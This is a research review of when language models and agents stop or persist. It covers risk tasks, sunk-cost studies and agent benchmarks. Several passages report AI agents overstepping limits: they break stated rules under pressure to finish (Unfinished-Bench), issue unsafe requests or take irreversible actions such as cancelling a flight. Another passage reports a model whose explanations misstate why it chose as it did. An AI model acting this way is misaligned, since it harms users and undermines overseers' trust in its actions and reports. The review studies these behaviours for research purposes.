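Lee and colleagues put "addiction" in the title of their slot-machine paper and use "addiction-like" for choices that resemble clinical signs of problem gambling, such as chasing losses and losing control of bet size. They do not claim that the models experience craving, withdrawal or suffering.

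### Balloons and cards

Psychologists measure risk-taking with two other games that players can quit. In the balloon task, each pump adds to the player's winnings but may burst the balloon, in which case the player loses those winnings. The player can cash out at any point. In the Columbia Card Task, the player turns over cards that mostly add points, but a loss card takes points away and ends the round.

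Unlike the slot machine, these games reward some play. Suppose each pump adds one point and has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon. With n points at stake, another pump leaves the player with 0.9 × (n + 1) points on average, which is more than n when n is below nine. To maximize average points, a player should therefore cash out at nine.

A player who waits until 19 has gone too far by that standard, but the reason can't be determined from that number alone. The player may like risk, since 19 is the best stopping point for someone who values winnings by the square of the points. The player may also have misjudged the balloon, since stopping at 19 would earn the most points on average if the chance of bursting were 5%. Or the player may have been slow to stop.

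Coda-Forno and colleagues included the balloon task in a set of psychological tests they gave to models from 2023 and earlier. The models did badly, either taking no risks or always risking everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat version behaved in opposite ways but got the same score, which is possible because a player who never pumps and one who always pumps until the balloon bursts both win nothing.

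### Asking a model how much risk it takes

Two studies from 2026 suggest that models report their own appetite for risk inaccurately, which limits how far an experimenter can use their answers to explain when they stop.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to play the card task and compared the answers with their play. The average correlation within each model was 0.22 when the questions and the game were in the same conversation, so the answers accounted for about 5% of the variation in play. In separate conversations, it was 0.12. Even the higher figure may overstate the link, because a model that can see its earlier answers may play to match them. Answers to broad personality questions, such as whether the model sees itself as outgoing or anxious, predicted almost nothing.

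In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason inside four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Like Lee and colleagues, they added patterns to the models' internal activity. They measured the effect on questionnaire answers and on play in the balloon and card tasks.

Patterns built from descriptions of a type of person, such as a thrill-seeker, reliably changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but reliably changed play in none of 40. Patterns built from the model's own choices changed play in all 16 tests but had little effect on the answers. Combining the two kinds of pattern could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks, or the other way round.

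The patterns built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so these two standard measures of risk-taking don't seem to reflect a single appetite for risk in these models. However, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* that five of six other models kept the same order of riskiness across three different tasks.

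The experiment also measured play by having the model choose once, in advance, how far to go. This is a reasonable way to measure risk-taking, but the model does not choose repeatedly between continuing and stopping.

### Separating a taste for risk from reluctance to stop

In the slot-machine, investment and balloon games, continuing is risky and stopping is safe. A model that likes risk and a model that is reluctant to stop will therefore both keep playing, and a model that dislikes risk may look like one that gives up easily. In the standard balloon task, cashing out also ends only the current balloon rather than the whole task, and the player goes straight on to the next one.

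Researchers can also measure risk-taking in tasks that don't let players quit. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players know the odds and choose what share of their points to bet. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* reports that people bet more as the odds improved, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds. A model that bets this much could quickly go bankrupt on a slot machine even if it were not reluctant to quit.

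Decisions to stop don't always follow the level of risk. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 took on different personas in a gambling game and chose whether to play or stop. Uncertainty distinguished the two choices better than the risk score did, and the average risk score was lower when the model stopped (40) than when it played (59). These correlations don't show that uncertainty made it stop.

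A better test of reluctance to stop would remove the risk from continuing. Each further round could cost exactly 50 cents, the average loss on a $5 slot-machine bet, with no chance of winning. A taste for risk would not explain why a player continued that game. If a model keeps playing the slot machine but quits this version at once, it probably played the slot machine for the chance of winning. If it keeps playing both, it may have misunderstood the rules, or the money it has already lost may be influencing its choice. Checking the second explanation would require a separate sunk-cost experiment.

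## Finding out why a model kept going

A model that keeps playing a losing game may have misjudged the odds, followed an instruction to play, or tended to repeat its last choice. These causes can produce identical records of play. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change one feature of the game at a time and check whether the model then stops sooner.

### Eight explanations and how to test them

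| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of value | Ask for the odds in a separate conversation | The estimate is too high, and continuing would be right if it were correct |
| Obedience to the task instruction | State in the prompt that stopping is acceptable | The model stops much sooner |
| Habit of repeating the last action | Swap the labels, and make ending the game the default | The model follows the old label or accepts either default |
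| Risk-seeking | Replace the gamble with a sure cost of the same average size | The model quits |
| Sunk cost | Remove the past outlay but keep the same prospects | The model stops sooner |
| Commitment to a goal | Present the same history as another player's | The model stops sooner |
| Misunderstood stop action | Ask what stopping does, and include a game in which stopping is obviously best | The model answers wrongly or plays the obvious game to the end |
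| Preference for continuing as such | Apply the other controls, then vary the payment for stopping | The model still gives up points to continue |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model, and some controls affect more than one of them. For example, presenting the history as another player's removes both the model's own past spending and its commitment to a goal.

The effect of sunk cost is hard to isolate in a bandit because past losses are also evidence about the arm. A model that has lost ten times should expect less from the next pull, so deleting those losses from its history would change both how much it has lost and what it should expect. A cleaner method is to set an entry fee of 0 or 20 points by coin toss before the first pull. The player can't recover the fee, and it gives no information about the arms. If a model plays longer when the fee is 20 points, the fee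 itself is affecting its decision.

### Measuring the bias in points

It is easier to compare these effects if they are all in points. The experimenter offers a payment for stopping now, varies it across many separate conversations, and finds the amount at which the model stops half the time. This amount, $g_{50}$, is the model's indifference point. If $g^*$ is the payment at which stopping and continuing are equally good, then

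$$\text{bias}=g_{50}-g^*$$

Suppose one pull remains, with a 55% chance of winning 5 points and a 45% chance of losing 5. The pull is worth 2.75 − 2.25 = 0.5 points on average, so the player should stop if offered more than 0.5 points to do so. If the offer has to reach 2 points before the model stops half the time, its bias towards continuing is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. A negative bias would mean that the model tends to stop too early.

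The offer must lapse if the model continues. Under the stopping rule described earlier, the player also received the outside option after the last pull. Raising the outside option there adds the same amount to both choices, so a good player wouldn't respond to it.

Testing several payments is also important, because random choices can look like a bias. The table shows how often two invented players stop in the example above.

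| Payment for stopping | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased but consistent player | 2% | 5% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Unbiased but erratic player | 44% | 50% | 56% | 68% | 78% | 85% |

At a payment of 3 points, both players should stop. The erratic player continues more often, although it has no bias towards continuing, so you need the whole curve to distinguish erratic play from bias.

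As a control, the experimenter can then repeat the measurement with the same gamble offered as a single choice outside any game. Suppose the model needs 1.7 points to give up the gamble there. A preference for risk could then account for 1.2 of the 1.5 points, leaving about 0.3 for other explanations. This subtraction is approximate, since the effects may not be additive.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses binary search to find how large a delayed payment must be before a model prefers it to an immediate one. The search halves the range of possible amounts up to 20 times, and records "no boundary found" if the model still chooses the immediate payment over a delayed one 20 times as large. This takes fewer queries than repeating each of a fixed set of offers, but it is less reliable because one erratic answer can send the search into the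 wrong half of the range.

The order of the options should also vary, with stopping listed first in half the conversations. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position affects choices mainly when the two options are close in value, as they are near the indifference point.

A model that never stops has no measurable indifference point. If it makes no stops in 200 episodes, its true stopping rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for an estimated proportion). For zero stops in n episodes, that upper end is

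$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}=\frac{3.84}{203.84}\approx 0.019$$

The 200 episodes must be independent. Two hundred choices within one long episode would be much weaker evidence, because each choice becomes part of the history for the next.

The experimenter should also keep raising the offer. In the example, the last pull can win at most 5 points, so an offer of 6 beats every possible result. Risk-seeking can't explain refusing that offer, and a misunderstanding becomes a much more likely explanation.

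### Checking the model's estimate

A model's estimate of its chance of success can affect whether it opts out. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 factual questions and measured each model's confidence in its answers. They then repeated the questions with an option to decline. A model's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline, and they fitted a curve to its choices to find the confidence level at which it declined half the time.

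To test whether confidence caused the choices, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. It declined fewer questions when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions. The finding therefore covers only models that used the option to decline, but the models that rarely use it matter most for studying over-persistence.

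The same method works for a bandit. The experimenter can ask the model, in a conversation that doesn't mention stopping, how likely the next pull is to win, and compare the answer with the model's choice in the game.

Separate bets can show whether the model acts on that estimate elsewhere. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers bets that gain 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if a prediction is right and lose 1 point if it is wrong, while declining scores zero. These bets break even at probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%. A model that gives a prediction a 15% chance should accept the bets that gain 19 and 9 points and decline the other two. If it bets this way but keeps pulling an arm with equally poor odds, it probably isn't continuing because of a wrong estimate.

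### Permission to stop

In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of 97 multi-stage analysis tasks, an agent should stop when a required earlier step has failed. Under one version of the instructions, a justified stop counted as completing the task, and continuing wrongly earned no credit. Even so, 12 of 13 agents made the right choice in less than half of the cases where they should have stopped, so an instruction to finish the task can't fully explain why they kept going.

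Lack of permission to stop was a large part of why Astra, an OpenAI model, kept going. Permission raised its correct decisions from 2.3 to 10.0 out of 16, although it also sometimes made Astra stop when it should have continued. DeepSeek-v4-pro stopped correctly only 23% of the time with permission, but 44% when the prompt gave the rules for when a failed step should end the work. DeepSeek seems to have needed a rule for recognising when to stop more than it needed permission.

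The wording of the permission to stop matters because an order to stop also tests obedience. The stricter instructions used by Bonagiri and colleagues, for example, described quitting as a responsibility. A model that stops only when given such instructions may be just as obedient as one that never stops.

The prompt can also make stopping seem like something other than an ordinary move. In one version of their prompt, Ensign and colleagues listed feeling disrespected, upset or uncomfortable among the reasons for leaving a conversation. A model might treat that option as a way to complain and ignore it when it is only losing points in a game. The wording "Stop and receive 2 points" makes it clearer that stopping is an ordinary move.

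### Whether it matters whose history it is

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, usually after giving it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't.

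The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This suggests that Gemma had stuck to its first answer because the answer was its own.

Researchers also tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. In a simple task about which of two numbers was even, they replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was still using the question.

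Seeing its own answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Commitment to a choice can therefore distort the estimate itself. If an experimenter asks for the odds while the model can see its past choices, they may mistake commitment for an ordinary error of judgement. It would be better to ask twice, presenting the same record once as the model's own and once as another player's.

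Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found no clear effect of ownership. Their agents searched small collections of fictional documents for the answer to a question. Some runs began with a history of ten searches along a trail that led nowhere, while comparison runs began with an equally long history of neutral searches.

Eight of nine models were less likely to change direction after the dead-end history than after the neutral one. Qwen3-Next changed direction in 23.5% of runs after the dead-end history, compared with 87% after the neutral history and 100% with no history. For the other seven, the rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. In a separate comparison, describing the same work as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference.

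Sunk cost is one possible explanation, but the trail may also have still seemed worth following. The dead-end searches led from one name to the next, whereas the published example of a neutral history jumps between unrelated documents. The dead-end prompt also told the agent to continue "from where you left off", so the agents may have been following that instruction.

The two studies may have reached different results on ownership because they presented it differently. In the latitude experiment, the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply. In Xiao and Yu's ownership comparison, both versions appeared as a summary in the user's message. Stating that the work was the agent's own may have had less effect than including a record of the agent doing it.

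Researchers can't always use invented histories as a control. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked the fabricated tool records, so Xiao and Yu could test that model only with the written summaries. They also tried letting agents build their own histories by rigging the first five searches to favour the dead end. Qwen3-Next then changed direction in 24 of the 25 runs that reached a normal search, but the other 175 runs ended before that point. The 24 successes are therefore weak evidence of how often it would abandon a dead end it had chosen without rigged searches.

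### Sunk-cost experiments

Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people keep investing in a failing project because they have already invested in it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this in 6,500 trials across four studies.

In a version of a classic experiment, the model gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then split another $20 million between them. After poor results, it gave the first division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment did the opposite, investing most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

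A study in which o4-mini advised a company's vice-president is harder to interpret. After poor results, the model never endorsed a plan to reinvest in the same division, but it endorsed moving the money to the other division only 12.6% of the time. It may have preferred to split the money, or it may have objected to something else in both plans.

Barkett and colleagues report much more escalation when two copies of the model discussed the investment. The rate was 46.2% when one copy made the decision and the other advised, and 99.2% when they decided as equals. The published figures are inconsistent, however. The average share of money going to one division is given as 46% in one condition, 99% in the other and 49% overall, but the two groups were almost the same size, so the overall figure should be about 73%. The 99.2% therefore needs checking against the raw data.

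The fourth study gave o4-mini the role of an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's tuition to pay, and held stock options tied to that division. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the study had no version without these pressures, and the researchers compared the result only with an even split. The stock options also gave the character a future financial incentive to support the division, which is different from a sunk cost.

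*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The experiment compared how often the model continued a project with and without a sentence about past investment. The 12 conditions, each with 160 scored responses, varied whether the prompt named the psychological effect, whether the scenario was a textbook or an invented one, and which personality, if any, the model had. The difference was zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, while the comparable human effect is about 35 points.

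That is a clear null result, but the test was easy. The prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model had no value to estimate. Even a substantial bias might not have changed its choice. If stopping is worth 20 points more than continuing, a model with a bias of 1.5 points will still stop.

Some older evidence points the other way. *CogBias* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though stopping had the higher expected value. But Bose cites a 2026 comparison of eight models in which the effect was weak or negligible.

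### The goal-commitment task

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* tests commitment with a fishing game. In each of 300 rounds, the player receives offers of crab, octopus and fish and adds one of them to a net. The net holds 33 units of a single kind, and filling it scores a point. Choosing a different kind empties the net first. The offers drift over time and sometimes jump, so abandoning a partly filled net can be worthwhile.

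Suppose the net holds 12 crab and the offers stay at 3 crab or 8 fish per round. Filling the net with crab would take seven more rounds, while starting again with fish would take five, so the player should switch. With 24 crab in the net, filling it would take only three more rounds, so the player should stay with crab. The sunk cost is the time already spent catching the crab, not the crab themselves, which reduce the work that remains.

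The researchers estimated how valuable abandoning the net had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. For an optimal player, this indifference point is 0. A positive value means the player stays too long, and a negative value means the player switches too soon.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
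| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't in the table because it switched only 10 times in 40 runs of 300 rounds, too few to estimate an indifference point. The researchers call that point theoretically infinite, but the game never offered Claude a large fixed payment to switch, so we don't know whether one would have led it to do so.

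The researchers shuffled the order of the offers, so Claude wasn't just choosing the first one on the list, but it could still have been repeating a word. In the study's main game, players choose which potion to brew, and changing potions doesn't destroy any progress. Claude still repeated its previous choice 93% of the time, even though it found the right recipe in only 7% of trials. When the researchers renamed the potions as acrobatic moves, Claude's success rate rose to 45%, but it still repeated its choice 96% of the time.

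This makes a general habit of repetition, like the perseveration seen in ordinary bandit tasks, at least as plausible an explanation as commitment to a goal. A good test would be the first choice after each net fills up, when the new net is empty and a player loses nothing by switching to a better offer. If Claude stayed with crab even then, neither sunk cost nor unfinished progress could explain it.

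The table also shows that similar indifference points can have different causes. Qwen3 32B had an indifference point close to people's, but it filled fewer nets than they did and chose the best alternative less often when it switched. Some of its apparent persistence may come from poor judgement of the offers.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Information about prospects | What leaving gives up | Choices per run | Result |
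|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, single investor | Past financial results | Nothing | Two | Less money for the failing division |
| Barkett and colleagues, championed division | Long decline in performance | Support for the division behind the character's stock options and reputation | One | 69% of the money for the failing division |
| Bose | Statement that abandoning is more cost-effective | Nothing | One | No sunk-cost effect |
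| Goal-commitment task | Offers that drift and jump | Progress in the net | 300 | Most models switched too late |

The clearest difference is how much the model had to work out. The prompts in Bose's study practically contained the answer, while players of the fishing game had to compare the rounds needed to finish one net with those needed to fill another. A model could handle sunk costs perfectly in the written scenarios and still misjudge the fishing game.

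Leaving also had a real downside in the fishing game, so some persistence was correct and the experiment had to measure how much was too much. By round 200 of that game, the prompt contains a long record of the model's own choices, which may encourage repetition, whereas a single investment decision has no such record.

The three research teams also tested different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. A fairer comparison would give one model both a written investment scenario and the fishing game. It would also vary the prospects of the project in the written scenario from clearly bad to clearly good, with and without the past investment, to show whether that investment shifts the indifference point.

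### Why the model's explanation doesn't settle it

Asking a model why it continued, or reading its reasoning, may not reveal the cause, as another experiment by Bose shows. In a version of the Asch conformity test, gpt-oss-120B had to judge the lengths of lines after several other players had all given the same wrong answer. It followed them 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, but never when the prompt presented the test as a routine task. In its explanations, the model gave the correct length and wrote that it was following the group's consensus.

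The group was just as unanimous when the model ignored it. Naming the experiment changed the model's choice, so an explanation that mentions only the consensus is incomplete. A model in a stopping test could likewise write about recovering its losses because gamblers in stories explain themselves that way. It could also give a textbook warning about sunk costs and keep playing.

A model's explanations are still useful for deciding which control to run first. If a model writes that it has already spent too much to quit, the experimenter can randomise the entry fee. If it plays just as long after paying nothing, its past spending didn't make it continue.

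## Whether small games predict persistence in working agents

The controls described above can show why a model keeps playing a losing game, but not whether it would also keep working on a hopeless software bug. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving the same models a stopping game and a set of realistic jobs and comparing when they stop. But many studies of stopping in working agents now show what a small game would have to predict.

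### What changes in real work

Success is harder to recognise in real work than in a bandit task, where the model sees every payoff as a number. A coding agent usually has to decide for itself whether it has finished. It can run its own tests, but a patch that passes those may still fail the user's.

The value of stopping is also unclear for a working agent because it depends on the user, whereas a bandit prompt can specify it in points. A report that the database is down is useful to someone who can restart it, but much less useful to someone who has left for the weekend and needs the figures on Monday.

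An agent's actions can also be hard to undo, whereas pulling an arm in an ordinary bandit leaves the arms unchanged. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, asked agents to rebook a flight, seven models noticed that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other only after cancelling the old one, when stopping no longer helped the passenger.

An agent's stopping rate depends on its harness as well as its model. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from partly finished tasks, kept the model and tools the same, and changed only the rule for ending a run. With an ordinary controller, 40 of 66 runs ended before the record supported the agent's answer, compared with none under a rule that required supporting evidence.

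### Declining a task that shouldn't be done

Liu, Zhang and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail that makes it wrong to carry out the second, such as missing information, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent passes the pair only if it does the first task and either refuses the second or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most a quarter of the pairs.

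The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Within a pair, success on one task barely predicted success on the other, so doing a task well and recognizing when to decline one appear to be largely separate abilities.

Part of the shortfall comes from runs in which the agent did not take the harmful action but never said that it was declining. Liu and colleagues count these as failures, and they make up 17.8% of the agent's runs on tasks it should have declined. In 63% of the pairs, the agent could have spotted the problem before using any tool. Those pairs are more like a game in which every arm is known to lose than like a long losing streak.

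Luo, Wen and Wang's *Agentic Abstention* (2026) tests how quickly agents stop. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tasks so that some are impossible, for example because the item the user wants is missing. Zhang and colleagues note that it uses a fixed search budget, which can act as a deadline. Some agents might therefore stop because the budget is running out rather than because they have noticed that the task is impossible.

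### Carrying on after the evidence is in

The repair tasks with broken environments come closer to measuring over-persistence. Chen and colleagues marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know that only outside help could remove the obstacle. Agents reached that point in 98.6% of runs with a lasting obstacle and then made another 39 tool calls on average.

Only 20.1% of these runs ended within ten steps of that point, compared with 45.3% when the researchers added the handover tool and its instructions. Both figures come from 4,344 matched pairs of runs by eight models.

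The table shows how the models behaved without the tool. The first column of figures gives the share of ordinary repair tasks, with nothing broken, that each model solved.

| Model | Ordinary tasks solved | Calls after sufficient evidence | Runs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% |
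| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% |

Skill at the task would have predicted persistence poorly here. The best and worst repairers both stopped fairly soon, while the four in between kept going.

Carrying on also made runs less safe. Without the handover tool, 3.9% of runs with sufficient evidence went on to include a request the researchers classed as unsafe, compared with 0.7% when the tool was available.

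The search experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps explain why the evidence has so little effect. After each search, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. When the search tool had permanently failed, the models called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time but mostly kept searching.

To find out what made them stop, the researchers compared decisions at the same step after two kinds of history:

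$$\Delta = P(\text{stop}\mid\text{all results useless}) - P(\text{stop}\mid\text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

A model that stops because useless results are piling up should have a positive Δ. Four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value may be reasonable, because a model that has found something useful has more material for an answer. But in a separate analysis of the three smaller models, each extra useless result barely changed their chance of stopping.

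Telling these smaller models that they had eight actions made them answer, mostly on the eighth. When the budget doubled, they moved their answers to the sixteenth action, which roughly doubled their searches without improving their success. If they had been tested with only one budget, answering at the limit could have looked like good judgement, and a bandit task with only one horizon has the same weakness.

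Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, so newer models may be improving.

Zhang and colleagues compare their result to the knowing-doing gap in bandits, in which Gemma 2 calculated the right arm and pulled another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar gaps elsewhere, such as models that predict an opponent's next move without adapting to it, but doesn't trace them to a common cause. The Gemma models stayed with familiar arms and the search agents stayed with a familiar tool, so a habit of repetition could explain both, but the experiments used different models.

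A harness can act on a model's judgments when the model does not. Forcing an answer after five useless results in a row raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. In *BAGEN* (2026), ending a run as soon as the model predicted failure cut the tokens spent on failed runs by 28% to 64%, but also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

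### Carrying on after the work is done

Agents also keep working after they appear to have succeeded. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 6,000 runs in which eight open models tried to fix software bugs. It scored the patches from each stage of a run with tests the agent never saw.

After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands. These made up 42% of the cost of those runs in the mini-SWE-agent harness and 66% in the SWE-agent harness. In 80% to 87% of cases in mini-SWE-agent, the model then submitted the patch it already had.

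That looks wasteful, but extra checking sometimes finds a real bug. Yang and colleagues break down the effect of an early-stopping rule on the share of bugs fixed:

$$\Delta Q = -\,r\,u\,\delta$$

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and δ is the net share of those changes that turn a failing patch into a working one. Suppose r is 80%, u is 10% and δ is 10%. The rule then lowers the success rate by 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. If u is 40% instead, the success rate falls by 3.2 percentage points.

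Qwen3.6-27B showed much the same contrast. In mini-SWE-agent, it changed its patch after a pass in about 10% of stopped runs, and stopping early lost 0.3 points. In SWE-agent, the figures were about 40% and 2.8 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early helped. Continuing to work after a pass can therefore help or harm, depending on the setup.

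Waiting for two passes on an unchanged patch before stopping was a safer rule. In 386 new runs, it cut costs by 23% and lowered success by 1.0 point, although the true loss could be more than 2 points.

### Stopping too early

On long, open-ended jobs, agents often show the opposite fault and stop too early. On the AutoLab research tasks, about two-thirds of runs ended because the agent stopped. *Long-Horizon Scaling* also reports that 77% of runs ended early on FrontierSWE, a set of software projects with a 20-hour limit.

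To estimate how many points the agents lost by stopping, the researchers looked at other runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at the time of the stop but kept working. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The benchmarks' scoring ignores time spent, so by that measure many of the stops were premature. A user who pays by the hour might disagree, since the two models that stopped earliest on AutoLab gained the most points per hour worked.

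The agents usually stopped just after submitting work, whether or not it was an improvement. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the same runs' other submissions.

A simple rule for this setting is that another step is worth taking if

$$\pi\,\mu(g) > c$$

where π is the chance of a new best score in that step, μ(g) is the expected size of the improvement, and c is the cost of the step. The size depends on the headroom g, which is how far the current score falls below what other runs have reached. Suppose the chance is 5% and a step costs half a point. A run with an expected improvement of 20 points should continue, since 0.05 × 20 = 1, but one with an expected improvement of 4 points gains only 0.2 per step.

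In the recorded runs, a long spell without progress made a new best result less likely in the near term, but had no detectable effect on the size of the improvement when one came. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, a losing streak is direct evidence that the arm is poor. A model that had learned from bandits to leave after a losing streak could therefore abandon the jobs with the most left to gain.

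*UltraHorizon* shows how much less work agents do when they can choose when to finish. In a task where they had to find the hidden rules that transform letter sequences, five models made 54 to 99 tool calls when required to take 50 steps, but only 18 to 25 when they could stop at will. Qwen3-235B scored 6.4 points lower on that task when it could choose when to stop. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 4 points higher on each of the benchmark's other two tasks when it could choose, so a fixed length isn't always better.

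Early stopping may also get worse as tasks grow. The largest tasks in *SkillHorizon* (2026) involved about sixteen times as much work as the smallest. Among failed runs that ended with a final answer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically left 9% of its allowance unused on the smallest tasks and 54% on the largest. For a Gemini model, the share rose from 18% to 96%.

But an agent that stops early doesn't necessarily give up easily. Most incomplete runs in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, ended because the agent stopped. Gemini Flash and Muse Spark mainly lacked information about what to do next. When the researchers supplied a verified route through the task, Gemini Flash's success rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark's from 44.0% to 97.2%.

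The time limit matters too. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs were still going when their 90 minutes ran out. The agents in those runs may have been too slow or pursuing the wrong approach, but they had not quit.

### Being pressed to finish

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the harness discourages stopping. Twelve open models worked on 97 office scenarios in which they could not complete the whole task without breaking a rule. To comply, they had to stop short and report back.

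In the version with pressure, the agent had instructions to finish the task, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped. The average rate of rule-breaking rose from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it.

In half of the cases where a model broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before the harness had sent it back even once, so the opening instruction mattered as well as the repeated messages. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents, compared with 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

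An experimenter could add the same pressure to a bandit by asking the model to continue each time it chose to stop. That would measure how easily the harness overrides a decision to quit. It wouldn't show what the model does when continuing means breaking a rule, because continuing a bandit breaks no rule.

### Training a model to stop

If stopping well is a general skill, training it on one kind of task should help on another. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) used simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient to train small models to recognise when they had enough information.

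The researchers looked for a question whose answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "terminate". Then they replaced that last question and answer with a pair that left the chance below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". The two conversations are otherwise the same, so the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the results.

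The model trained with the new method chose better stopping points than either the original model or a version trained on ordinary examples, which had mostly learned to stop as conversations got longer, regardless of their content. On skin conditions, which were outside the training set, its advantage was smaller, and the other two did worse than asking a fixed number of questions.

This is encouraging, but diagnosing skin conditions is still a diagnosis task. The researchers also applied the method to mathematics, but they trained a separate model for it, so they didn't test whether learning to stop in one field helps in the other. Yang and colleagues similarly trained agents to stop after two passes, which cut the cost of unseen software tasks by 30% and lowered success by 1.2 points. To test transfer from small games, researchers could train a model to stop well in a bandit task and then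 give it software bugs to fix.

### Whether persistence carries over between tasks

A bandit task can predict persistence elsewhere only if a model's tendency to continue is reasonably stable. Sun and colleagues' study of risk is partial evidence that some tendencies are stable. Six models steered a drone through uncertain winds, assigned urgency levels to patients and divided money among investments. The models also rated the danger each time, so the researchers could separate how risky a situation seemed to a model from how boldly it acted.

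Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Random orders would match this way once in 14,400 times, or at most once in 2,400 after allowing for the choice of which model to leave out. The sixth model, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone task's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) with each of the other tasks was only 0.33, which could easily be chance.

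Sensitivity to risk did not carry over between tasks, so a model whose caution rose sharply with danger in one task might respond less sharply in another. This sensitivity matters more for stopping than general boldness does, because stopping well depends on responding to evidence.

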